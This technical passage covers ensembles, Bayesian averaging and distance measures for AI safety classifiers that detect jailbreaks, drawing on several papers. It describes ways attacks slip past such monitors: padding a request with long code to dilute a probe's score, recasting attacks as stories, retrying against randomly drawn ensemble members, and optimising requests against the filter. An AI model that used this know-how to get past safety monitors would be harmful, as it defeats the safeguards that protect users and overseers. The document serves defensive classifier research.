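Most of the Bayesian methods for adapters sample around a single trained model, whereas an ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained classifiers, called its members. In a deep ensemble, the members have the same design and training data but start from different random weights and usually see the examples in a different order. Bagging trains each member on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. A mixed ensemble combines different kinds of classifier, such as a guard model that reads the text of a request and a probe that reads the protected model's activations.

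### What averaging guarantees

Let $p_1$ to $p_M$ be the probabilities that $M$ members give to the true label of a request. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean:

$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m \ge \left(\prod_m p_m\right)^{1/M}$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (-\ln p_m)$

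The left side is the log loss of the averaged probability, and the right side is the members' mean log loss. The inequality holds for every request, including attacks that no member was trained on. If two members give a harmful request probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their mean loss is 1.20, while their averaged probability, 0.5, has a loss of 0.69.

Despite this guarantee, an ensemble can do worse than its best member, as it does here, where the first member alone has a loss of only 0.11. Averaging also doesn't help if every member gives an attack a probability of 0.01, because the average is then 0.01 too. Bagged members may each be worse than one classifier trained on all the data, so the ensemble can improve on its members' mean loss and still have a higher loss than that classifier.

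Averaging does not always improve the verdict. Suppose three members estimate the probability that a harmful request is harmful as 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, two of them are right, but the average is 0.43, so the request passes. The average still has a log loss of 0.84, lower than the members' mean log loss of 1.11.

Averaging can also worsen calibration. The confidence of an averaged prediction is never higher than the members' mean confidence, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the verdict. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident and worsens it otherwise. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) trained 16 LoRA adapters for an image classifier with 100 classes. Averaging them raised accuracy from 79.6% to 82.5% and lowered the log loss from 0.67 to 0.59, but ECE rose from 1.4% to 3.5% because the ensemble was underconfident.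 Temperature scaling after averaging corrected nearly all of the underconfidence. On photographs of skin lesions, where the single model was overconfident, averaging reduced ECE from 8.5% to 3.7%.

### How much shared errors limit the gain

Suppose each member's error, the gap between its output and the right one, averages zero across requests and has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The variance of the average adds up $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances and divides the total by $M^2$, which gives

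$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The table gives the share of a single member's variance that remains:

| Members | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 50% | 80% |

If the correlation between members is 0.8, ten members do about as well as 1.2 independent ones, and adding 90 more would hardly help. The same formula gives the effective sample size of a set of near-duplicate attacks.

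Now take ten guard models that all trained on the same 2,000 examples from five attack strategies. Each member's logit contains an error that all ten share, because it comes from the data, and a private error from the random start. These invented numbers show what could happen:

| Requests | Typical shared error | Typical private error | Correlation | Error of one member | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
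| Familiar strategies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| A sixth strategy | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Averaging nearly halves the error on familiar attacks but barely reduces it on the new one. The developer also can't use the members' disagreement to tell the two cases apart, because it reflects only the private error, which is the same in both. In practice, private errors often grow on unfamiliar inputs as well, so disagreement can be some sign of novelty, but it can't reveal the errors that the members share.

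For a linear probe with weight decay, random starting weights add no variety to the ensemble. The training loss has a single minimum, so every member reaches the same weights if training runs to completion.

Ordinary bagging produces different probes, but almost all of them still train on every attack strategy. With five strategies of 400 examples each, a resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, but the chance that it leaves out a given strategy entirely is $0.8^{2000}$, which is practically zero. A developer can resample whole strategies instead. Drawing five strategies with replacement leaves out any given one about 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), so each member sees between three and four different strategies on average. In an ensemble of ten, about three members will never have seen a given strategy, and their predictions on it give an estimate of performance on new attacks without further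 training. The disadvantage is that each member learns from fewer strategies, which may weaken it too much when there are only five.

### Ensembles of LoRA adapters

LoRA made ensembles of large language models practical, because the members can share one base model and each needs only its own small adapter. In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) used LLaMA-13B, which takes up 25 GB on disk, while each rank-8 adapter takes up 30 MB. They tested ensembles, usually of five adapters, on six small multiple-choice datasets, with 397 to 8,741 training questions each. None of the datasets is about safety.

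All the adapters start from the same pretrained model, so they lack much of the randomness of a normal deep ensemble. They still differ in the initial values of the LoRA matrix $A$ and the order of the training examples. In a test on commonsense questions, either difference alone was enough for ensembling to help, and the order of the examples contributed more.

Ensembling usually improved both accuracy and calibration, and it helped far more than Monte Carlo dropout. It did not prevent overfitting on the two smallest sets, which each have about 400 exam questions, one in social science and the other in science and technology. After 20 passes through the data, the ensembles had log losses of 2.72 and 4.04, worse than the 1.39 they would have scored by giving all four options equal probability.

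Wang and colleagues prevented the large rise in log loss by applying weight decay to the LoRA matrix $B$ at 10,000 to 100,000 times the default strength. At their learning rate, the strongest setting shrank $B$ by 5% at each training step, compared with 0.00005% by default. This usually lowered accuracy somewhat, but combining it with ensembling consistently gave the lowest log loss. Applying the decay only to $A$ left the log loss high, and applying it to both matrices reduced accuracy sharply.

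Regularisation can also make the members too similar. When the researchers stopped training very early, or added a strong penalty for departing from the pretrained model's predictions, the benefit of ensembling could vanish. Weight decay was least prone to this problem.

A year later, Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, tried the same idea with five adapters for Mistral-7B. They used learning rates 10 to 40 times lower and penalized the size of the product $BA$. The members began to overfit after a couple of passes through the data, when their validation loss rose while their accuracy hardly fell. On the commonsense questions, the ensemble's log loss worsened much less than the members' because the members had become confident in different answers. On the two small exam sets, the ensemble was not significantly better than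 a single adapter.

Balabanov and Linander attribute this to small training sets, on which the members overfit before they generalise. The low learning rates and the penalty may also have kept the members close together. Either way, the result is discouraging for red-team data, because these sets are the closest in size to a small collection of attacks. A developer with so few examples should probably work on regularisation before training a second member.

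### Members trained on different attack datasets

The members of BAGEL, an ensemble that detects malicious prompts, differ in their training data. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine copies of Meta's 86-million-parameter classifier Prompt Guard 2, each on a different public dataset. This is not bagging in the strict sense, because the datasets are not resamples of one collection. The researchers used 70% of the datasets' 408,556 samples for fine-tuning. The smallest dataset has 1,042 samples and the largest, a synthetic one, has 252,956.

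For each prompt, BAGEL picks five members at random and averages their scores. In a second version, a small language model called a router predicts which member suits the prompt best, and BAGEL adds two random members to that one. The test set contains 5,340 prompts from five other datasets, 79% of them malicious:

| System | Parameters | Misses | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
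| BAGEL, five random members | 430 million | 34.2% | 30.7% | 67.5% | 0.757 |
| BAGEL with router, three members | 324 million | 32.5% | 28.8% | 69.4% | 0.772 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 43.1% | 6.8% | 75.1% | 0.717 |
| Flagging every prompt | None | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.886 |

Hassan and colleagues emphasise F1, but note that flagging every prompt would score higher than either version of BAGEL. ShieldGemma does better on balanced accuracy, which is more informative here. BAGEL's false alarm rate is partly due to a hard test, since 210 of the 1,097 benign prompts deliberately imitate jailbreaks. But even if BAGEL with five members flagged all 210, it would also have flagged about 14% of the other benign prompts.

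Adding members improved F1 modestly, from 0.710 with one random member to 0.757 with five and 0.764 with all nine.

BAGEL added a tenth member trained on WildJailbreak to test how its ensemble adapts. On that dataset's own test prompts, F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.92 when the router selected a single member. About 90% of those prompts are malicious, so flagging everything would score 0.95. The improvement shrank as the router selected more members. Averaging dilutes a specialist's score. If one member gives an attack 0.99 and the other nine give it 0.05, the average is 0.14. Blocking a prompt whenever any member flags it would catch this attack, but ten members with independent false alarm rates of 1% would together flag almost 10% of benign requests.

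BAGEL also adjusts each member's probability by subtracting that member's best threshold and adding 0.5. A probability of 0.05 from a member with a threshold of 0.9 becomes −0.35. The averages are therefore not probabilities, and the log loss guarantee no longer applies to them. Random selection can also help attackers who retry. If BAGEL makes a fresh draw for each attempt and nine out of ten draws would block a given attack, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once.

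### Learned weights

A developer can learn how much weight to give each member on a given input instead of averaging them equally. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*. Their system, ARHOCD, screens social media posts, not requests to an AI system. They used three datasets, covering hate speech, rumours and extremist content, and expanded the training data with attacks generated by existing programs.

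ARHOCD first has a language model write several paraphrases of a post. Every member scores the original and all the paraphrases, which produces a table of probabilities with one row per member and one column per version of the text. The final probability is a weighted average of all the entries in the table.

The prior on the weights gives a member less weight if its scores vary a lot between paraphrases, and gives a version of the text less weight if the members disagree about it. A neural network then uses variational inference to learn from labelled examples how to improve on these weights. The weights change from post to post, so this resembles Minka's averaging over combinations more than a posterior over which single classifier is right. Chai and colleagues train the members and the weighting network on separate data, since a member that has memorised its training examples would look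 more reliable on them than it is. This is harder when there are few attack strategies to divide between the two datasets.

The prior also favors members that make consistent predictions, even when those predictions are wrong. A member that gives every paraphrase of an attack a 0.05 probability of being harmful has almost no variance, so the prior favors it. The method assumes that members' average predictions are about equal, which is plausible for familiar content but could be false for a new attack strategy.

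The paper's theoretical argument for more members leaves out correlation. If $M$ members score $N$ paraphrases and the original, and all predictions have variance $\sigma^2$, its lower bound on the probability of a correct verdict becomes

$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)M\delta^2}$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the expected average score and the threshold. Take five members, nine paraphrases, a $\sigma$ of 0.2 and a $\delta$ of 0.3. The bound is 99.1%. If any two of the 50 predictions have a correlation of 0.5, the same reasoning guarantees only 77%, and no number of extra members or paraphrases would raise it above 78%.

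Even classifiers of different designs may well make correlated errors. Chai and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Jin and others in which altered texts that fooled one type of neural network every time also fooled two other types 84.9% and 90.2% of the time.

### A probe combined with a guard model

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper on Anthropic's system, provides the best evidence that an ensemble can benefit from different kinds of members. It compares a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two guard models, one about a third the size of the other, on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. Every system was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

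Combining the two guard models reduced successful attacks only modestly. Combining the probe with the larger guard model reduced them much more, to well below the rate for either alone, even though the probe and the guard models were trained on the same distribution of examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a lower rank correlation on these attacks between the scores of the probe and the guard model than between those of the two guard models. This suggests that the probe and the guard model tend to miss different attacks, since a low score on an attempt to get a harmful answer is generally a mistake. This may be because the probe reads the protected model's activations instead of the text.

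The researchers chose each classifier's weight using the test set, which favours the combinations. But for the probe and the guard model, equal weights did almost as well.

The system averages logits rather than probabilities. The log loss guarantee still holds because log loss is also convex in the logit, but a very confident member has more influence. If two members output logits of 10 and −2, averaging the logits gives a probability of 0.98, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.56. Overconfidence in either member is therefore more dangerous, but a specialist can also override a member that is only mildly confident.

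The production version is a cascade in which the probe screens all traffic and passes some exchanges to a guard model. For those exchanges, the final logit is a weighted average of the probe's logit (55%) and the guard model's (45%). In a one-month trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The trial only recorded what the system would have refused.

| System | Compute relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
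|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard model that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and guard model | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large, and the refusal rate is low, though slightly higher than with the cascade of two guard models. The numbers don't show that adding the probe made the deployed system harder to break. At the vulnerability rate of the two-guard cascade, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the combination is more robust therefore comes mainly from the 7,000 recorded exchanges, in which no one was attacking this combination.

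All the classifiers in this system trained on synthetic exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they did not have to learn from a handful of attacks. The paper doesn't give the total number of exchanges, but the probe used about a quarter of them and did not improve with more.

### Is an ensemble a sample from the posterior?

Researchers often describe a deep ensemble as an approximate sample from the posterior. Balabanov and Linander make the connection explicit with variational inference. They choose a distribution made of very narrow peaks, one for each member. The variational objective then reduces to the sum of the members' ordinary training losses, plus a penalty on each one:

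$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|BA\|^2$

This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights, with variance $1/\lambda$. An ensemble can therefore have an explicit prior, although many don't.

Equal weights don't prevent an ensemble from approximating a Bayesian average, since a Monte Carlo average uses them too. But ensemble members, unlike posterior samples, are not drawn in proportion to their plausibility. Each member is the solution its training run reached, and nothing in the objective makes the members spread out as widely as the posterior does.

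The linear probe with 4,097 weights and 2,000 training examples shows how much ensemble members can differ from posterior samples. In directions that the training data don't constrain, posterior samples vary as much as the prior allows, while ensemble members trained to completion with weight decay all have a weight of zero. The members would therefore agree perfectly about an unfamiliar request that posterior samples would disagree about. Without weight decay, plain gradient descent leaves each member at its random starting value in those directions, so the distribution of starting values acts as a prior, even though nobody deliberately chose it as one.

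If only a minority of possible classifiers recognise a new attack, an ensemble of five or ten is also likely to include none of them. The earlier comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and BLoB only partly support the Bayesian view. A deep ensemble is a reasonable way to reduce the effect of random starts, but the disagreement among its members probably understates how uncertain the developer should be.

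### Making ensembles cheaper

If the members of an ensemble share a frozen backbone and differ only in their adapters, a guard model with ten adapters needs little more storage than one with a single adapter. Mühlematter and colleagues found that an ensemble of 16 adapters on one backbone had about 14 times fewer parameters than 16 separate image classifiers, used 9 times less memory and ran more than 5 times faster on single images. But each adapter changes the activations throughout the network, so every member still needs nearly all the computation of a full pass.

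Probes avoid this because they can all share a single pass, but they also share any blind spot in the backbone's activations.

Cascades reduce the average computation instead. If the first classifier costs $c_1$ per request and passes a share $f$ of requests to a second that costs $c_2$, the average cost is

$c_1 + f c_2$

In Anthropic's cascade of two guard models, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute per request was therefore $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of what the second model used, and the first model accounted for 77% of it. This is why replacing the first model with a probe that needs almost no compute saved so much.

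A cascade loses part of the ensemble's protection, however, because the second classifier can't correct the first one's misses on requests it never receives. If the first stage lets 5% of attacks through without escalating them, the whole system misses at least 5%, no matter how good the second stage is. The first stage's threshold for escalating therefore has to be low, but a false alarm at this stage only adds some computation. The developer should check the threshold on attack strategies that the first classifier was not trained on.

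Distillation replaces the ensemble with a single model, called the student. The developer runs the ensemble on many requests and trains the student to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities. Training minimises the log loss with these probabilities in place of yes-or-no labels, so the loss is lowest when the student matches them. The requests need no human labels, so the developer can use ordinary traffic.

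A student model distilled from the ensemble inherits the errors that the members share, and it isn't trained to match the ensemble on kinds of requests missing from the distillation data. It also loses the members' disagreement, so it can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The developer can preserve this distinction by training a second output to predict how much the members disagree.

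In a related case, Anthropic trained its probe on probabilities from one large classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, instead of from an ensemble. The probe performed about as well as one trained on the original yes-or-no labels.

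## Attacks unlike anything in the training data

An averaged classifier can catch an unfamiliar attack only if some of its members respond to it differently from the rest. Whether they do depends on why the attack is unfamiliar.

Some unfamiliar requests are harmless. Suppose all the benign training examples were customer questions in English, and a user asks in Welsh for help with a recipe. The training data provide little evidence about how to classify this request, so plausible classifiers may well disagree. Their disagreement correctly reflects the lack of data, but a filter that blocks requests whenever the classifiers disagree would turn away a harmless user.

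A new attack strategy can cause the same disagreement. But some new attacks, such as a harmful request written like a business memo, may have none of the features the classifiers learned to look for and otherwise resemble ordinary traffic. The classifiers then tend to agree that the attack is benign.

An attacker who optimises a request against the classifier until the average probability of harm is very low also keeps disagreement low, even without knowing that the operator measures it. Epistemic uncertainty, the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement, can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. If the average probability of harm is 1%, that entropy is 0.056 nats, so epistemic uncertainty is at most 8% of its maximum of 0.693 nats.

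### When every member learned the same marker

Suppose every attack in the training set used role-play, and all ten members of an ensemble learned to detect role-play. Given a harmful request without role-play, five members output a logit of −4 and five a logit of −6, so the average probability of harm is 1.0% and the log loss is 4.6. The epistemic uncertainty is only 0.003 nats because all ten members make similar wrong predictions. If one of the ten had learned to recognise dangerous content instead and gave the request a 0.95 probability of harm, the average would rise to 10% and the epistemic uncertainty to about 0.27 nats.

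Samples from the exact posterior are more likely to include such a dissenter, but they don't always. Take a linear probe with two inputs. One is $a$ if the request contains role-play and $-a$ if it doesn't, and the other is $b$ or $-b$ depending on whether the content is dangerous. In training, the two always occur together, so the data can't show which one matters. Give each weight a standard normal prior, and suppose that training settles the logit of familiar attacks at 5. Across the posterior, the logit of a dangerous request without role-play then has the following mean and standard deviation:

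$-5\,\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2ab}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$

| Strength of role-play input, $a$ | Strength of content input, $b$ | Mean logit | Standard deviation | Classifiers that flag the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | −3.0 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.3 | −4.9 | 0.6 | Practically none |

If role-play and dangerous content are equally strong in the activations, the posterior is split between classifiers that rely on each, and the resulting uncertainty is a clear warning. If role-play is much stronger, even exact Bayesian averaging produces confident but wrong predictions, because a classifier that relied on dangerous content would need a very large weight, which the prior makes implausible.

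Members can also share a blind spot because of their design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained only on short prompts because long ones raised the cost 22-fold, but they also tested the probes on very long prompts that combined a harmful request with large amounts of code. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

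This happens because the other tokens dilute the attack's score. If 1,000 tokens of an attack score 5 on average and 900,000 tokens of code score −5, the whole prompt scores −4.99. The researchers had trained 100 versions of each probe from different random starts and kept the one that did best on validation data. Averaging the scores of all 100 wouldn't have helped much, because every version would dilute the attack in the same way. An attention probe, which learns how to weight the tokens, still missed 87.9% of long attacks.

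Most of the best new designs missed only about 2% to 5% of long attacks. They use the highest-scoring part of a prompt instead of averaging over all of it. However, a long harmless prompt also has more parts that could score highly. Some designs that missed no long attacks, or almost none, flagged 7% to 82% of ordinary long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues warn that their error bars are wide and overlap for most of the systems they compare, so the ranking of the best designs is uncertain. The failure of simple averaging is much too large for such uncertainty to explain. The new designs also did not solve the problem of disguised attacks. The probe they selected for further tests missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 21%. The researchers add that their methods don't significantly reduce the success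 of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Weights that training never tested

A posterior can also contain too much disagreement. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did surprisingly badly on corrupted photographs in the experiments described earlier. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace this to weights that the training data leave undetermined. (Covariate shift is distribution shift in which the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not.)

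The simplest case is a feature that is zero in every training example. Its weight $w$ has no effect on the training predictions, so the posterior for $w$ is the same as the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay instead sets $w$ to zero.

Suppose this feature responds to Welsh, and all the training requests were in English. A linear probe gives a certain English attack a logit of 4. The same attack in Welsh sets the feature to 5, so the logit becomes

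$4 + 5w$

The single best fit has $w = 0$ and still gives the attack a 98% probability of harm. With a standard normal prior on $w$, 21% of the classifiers in the posterior classify the attack as benign, and the averaged probability falls to about 77%. The average stays above 50% because the noise is symmetrical, so Izmailov and colleagues regard linear models as largely safe from the problem, although the lower confidence can still matter at thresholds other than 50%.

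In a neural network, the noise can change the verdict. Suppose that the Welsh feature feeds two hidden units, each with its own weight $w$, and that each unit outputs

$\max(0, 5w)$

in response to the Welsh attack. Both units count as evidence that a request is benign, so the network multiplies their outputs by −3 and adds the results to the logit. In the single best fit, both outputs are zero and the probability of harm remains 98%. In the posterior, three quarters of the classifiers have at least one positive output, which is often large enough to outweigh the evidence of harm. The averaged probability falls to about 36%. If the units counted as evidence of harm, the same noise would push harmless Welsh requests towards a false alarm.

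The same thing happens if a fixed combination of features is constant throughout the training data, for example because two features always have the same value. The posterior keeps the prior's full spread in that direction, which adds uncertainty to the prediction for any request that breaks the pattern.

Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave the right answer on heavily pixelated photographs 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single network, even though averaging had been more than five points better on ordinary photographs. In their tests of smaller networks on handwritten digits, averaging with one choice of prior did no better than guessing when artificial fog obscured the digits, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks was right more than 90% of the time.

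They tested the explanation by adding noise to the digits in selected directions. Noise in the 50 directions along which the training data varied least badly reduced the accuracy of Bayesian averaging but hardly affected the single network. When the noise was in the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least in small image networks.

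Deep ensembles largely avoid the problem because their members all keep the unused weights near zero. This helps when a new feature is irrelevant, since disagreement about it would only be noise. But when the feature is the only sign of a new attack, the ensemble misses the attack with high confidence, and the training data can't distinguish the two cases.

The proposed repair makes this choice through the prior. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, after subtracting their means. Each hidden unit's first-layer weights get a Gaussian prior with covariance

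$\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, $\epsilon$ is a small positive number and $I$ is the identity matrix. In a direction that never varies in training, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the Welsh feature would change the probe's logit by about 0.05 instead of 5. The prior improved accuracy under most kinds of shift and made Bayesian averaging competitive with deep ensembles. But it helped little in one of the three networks tested, and averaging still did worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast.

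This prior uses inputs but no labels, so a developer could estimate $\Sigma$ from ordinary traffic, which covers far more kinds of request than a red-team collection. Features that vary in traffic but not among the labelled examples would then keep a wide prior, and the classifiers could still disagree about them. Nobody appears to have tried this with a safety classifier. The problem is probably common in safety classifiers, because a small training set leaves many directions undetermined. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian averaging can do worse than a single fit when data are very scarce, even without a deliberate shift.

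### Attacks aimed at the classifier itself

Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian averaging makes deliberate attacks harder. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that in one limiting case it does so for gradient-based attacks, which use the slope of the loss with respect to the input to choose how to change the input.

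Near an English request, each classifier's logit changes by $w$ for every unit of the unused Welsh feature. Some classifiers have a positive $w$ and others an equally large negative one, so the average slope is zero, and an attacker who follows it can't tell which way to change the feature. The spread in $w$ therefore hides the direction of attack at the starting point, and it also adds noise once a request has moved away from the training data.

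The paper proves that this cancellation is exact under several conditions:

- the network is infinitely wide
- the predictions average over the true posterior, not an approximation
- the data lie in a flat subspace of the possible inputs, such as a plane in three-dimensional space
- the classifier's loss is close to zero on all such data, so that no useful slope remains within the subspace.

The result covers only gradient-based attacks, and only the average. Each individual network can remain vulnerable.

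Bortolussi and colleagues also report experiments with networks of ordinary size. On handwritten digits, one standard attack failed on 86% of images when the network was a Bayesian one trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, compared with 33% when it was trained in the ordinary way. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 64% and 41%. The Bayesian networks were less accurate on unaltered images. On the digits, their accuracy was 91%, compared with 98% for ordinary training.

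Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, reached the opposite conclusion. They examined the code behind several earlier positive results, including those of this research group, and found implementation errors. Once they had corrected the errors, the evidence of robustness disappeared. They then tested networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, along with three cheaper approximations, on three tasks:

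- classifying altered images correctly
- using the network's uncertainty to detect altered images
- using the network's uncertainty to detect images from a different dataset.

Even fairly simple attacks defeated the networks on all three tasks. In the last task, the attacks made the networks reject ordinary images as unfamiliar. A similar attack on a safety filter could fill the review queue with harmless requests.

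Feng and colleagues accept the theoretical argument, so the two papers disagree only about real networks. No real classifier meets the proof's conditions, and the later paper's check of the code makes its negative findings more credible. The theory also concerns small changes to an input, whereas someone attacking a language model can rewrite the whole request. Developers therefore shouldn't count on Bayesian averaging to stop an attacker who can test requests against the filter.

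### Measuring distance from the training data

A classifier can measure how far a request lies from its training examples, which is a more direct sign that the request is unfamiliar than disagreement within an ensemble. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) proposes this partly because an ensemble still makes any mistake that all its members make.

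They ask which prediction has the smallest loss in the worst case, if nothing is known about the right labels outside the familiar domain. Let $q$ be the probability that a request belongs to that domain, and $p$ the classifier's probability of harm if it does. The answer is

$qp + (1 - q) \times 0.5$

If the classifier gives a request a 1% probability of harm but $q$ is only 0.6, the result is 21%. The worst case assumes that the true label outside the domain is the least favourable one. That assumption is reasonable for attackers but doesn't fit innocent users with unusual questions well, and their requests get the same 21%.

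The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) makes two changes to an ordinary network. One is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each hidden layer can stretch distances. Networks often map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation, which leaves later layers unable to separate them. Spectral normalisation helps keep distances between representations in line with distances between inputs.

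The second change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions depend on similarity to the training examples. Suppose there is one training example with a known logit of −5, the prior variance of a logit is 16, and similarity falls with distance $d$ as $e^{-d^2/2}$. A new request's logit then has these values:

| Distance from the example | Mean logit | Variance | Averaged probability of harm |
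|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −3.0 | 10.1 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.7 | 15.7 | 44% |
| 3 | −0.1 | 16.0 | 49% |

When an input is far from every training example, the prediction returns to 50%, whatever the label of the nearest example. SNGP approximates this layer with a single pass through the network. In tests on images and language, it consistently gave better predictions and calibration than other single-network methods, and it can also be used in an ensemble.

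Measuring distance from the training data helps only if the representation places attacks away from benign requests. If the harmful business memo lies close to ordinary business memos, SNGP confidently classifies it as benign, just as the ensemble that had learned only about role-play would.

### A detector tested on ten kinds of attack

A simpler measure of distance works with any trained classifier. The Mahalanobis distance compares a request's internal representation $f$ with the average $\mu$ of the familiar ones, and measures each direction relative to how much the familiar representations vary in it:

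$\sqrt{(f - \mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the familiar representations. A deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but as 5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used this distance to detect new jailbreaks. They fine-tuned a 137-million-parameter language model on about 19,000 short safe and unsafe prompts from the Aegis dataset. They then measured each request's distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt, and treated the request as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeded that of 99% of the training prompts.

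The test used 1,050 jailbreak prompts from ten kinds of attack and 954 ordinary prompts (314 safe and 640 plainly harmful). The detector found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply it flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The researchers also tried three other scores, including the variance of predictions across an ensemble or across repeated passes with dropout, but the Mahalanobis distance had the best F1 score, at 96.1%.

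The jailbreaks were not entirely new to the detector, because the researchers had trained the model to separate 17,176 other jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. All the ordinary training prompts were shorter than 100 characters, while many jailbreaks are long, so the detector may have caught some of them by length alone. Most importantly, every unfamiliar prompt in the test was an attack, so the 3.5% false alarm rate covers only familiar prompts and doesn't show how many unusual but innocent ones the detector would flag.

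AdaptiveGuard learns from the requests it flags. After a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, it reached its best detection rate on other attacks of the same kind, and its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. But a guard that had learned to block everything unusual could do just as well on both tests. In real use, someone would have to check which flagged requests were attacks before the guard learned from them.

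### Modelling typical requests

A detector can also learn from safe requests alone, so it doesn't need labelled attacks, which are scarce. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, collected about 40,000 safe prompts and used three embedding models to turn them into lists of numbers. For each new prompt, their system calculates four features per embedding model from the prompt's nearest neighbours. One feature records whether the prompt is at least as close to some safe example as that example's own $k$-th nearest neighbour. A statistical model of these features for safe prompts then scores how unusual each new prompt is. Detection came close to its full level with about 1,000 safe examples.

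The main measure was the false alarm rate when the system catches 95% of harmful prompts. The ranges cover two versions of the statistical model:

| Benchmark | Content | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social media posts | 2–3% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 16–17% |
| OR-Bench | Safe requests that look harmful | 22–25% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 45–54% |
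| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 59–67% |
| XSTest | Safe and harmful requests with similar wording | 81–88% |

On OffensEval, every other system in the comparison had a false alarm rate above 50%. But on OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals, a small version of Llama Guard 3 did better, at 14.8%. The XSTest result would make sense if that benchmark's harmful requests are worded much like ordinary ones, so that the detector has to flag most safe prompts to catch them.

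Ganguly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks must depart from typical language in order to work. Their tests give mixed support for this. Their system detected one kind of jailbreak, disguised as a student's question, with a false alarm rate of 4.4%. But neither their system nor any other did significantly better than chance on a dataset of paired replies in which the preferred and rejected versions differ only slightly. They attribute this to the large amount of toxic language in the "safe" replies.

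The low false alarm rates are probably also partly due to how the tests combined datasets. The harmful prompts came from each benchmark, while the safe ones generally came from the same sources as the training data, so a detector could do well by recognising the source, as Fomin's probes could. For instance, the system separated policy violations about human resources from safe prompts with an AUC above 0.99, but those safe prompts were general requests. The detector might rate ordinary questions about human resources as just as unusual, and measuring how often it flags them would require harmless requests about the new subject.

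## Turning uncertainty into decisions to block, allow or review

When a request looks unusual, or the models in an ensemble disagree about it, the operator can block it, allow it, or first get more information, such as a human review or a larger guard model's verdict. The best choice depends on the probability of harm and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The threshold that costs imply

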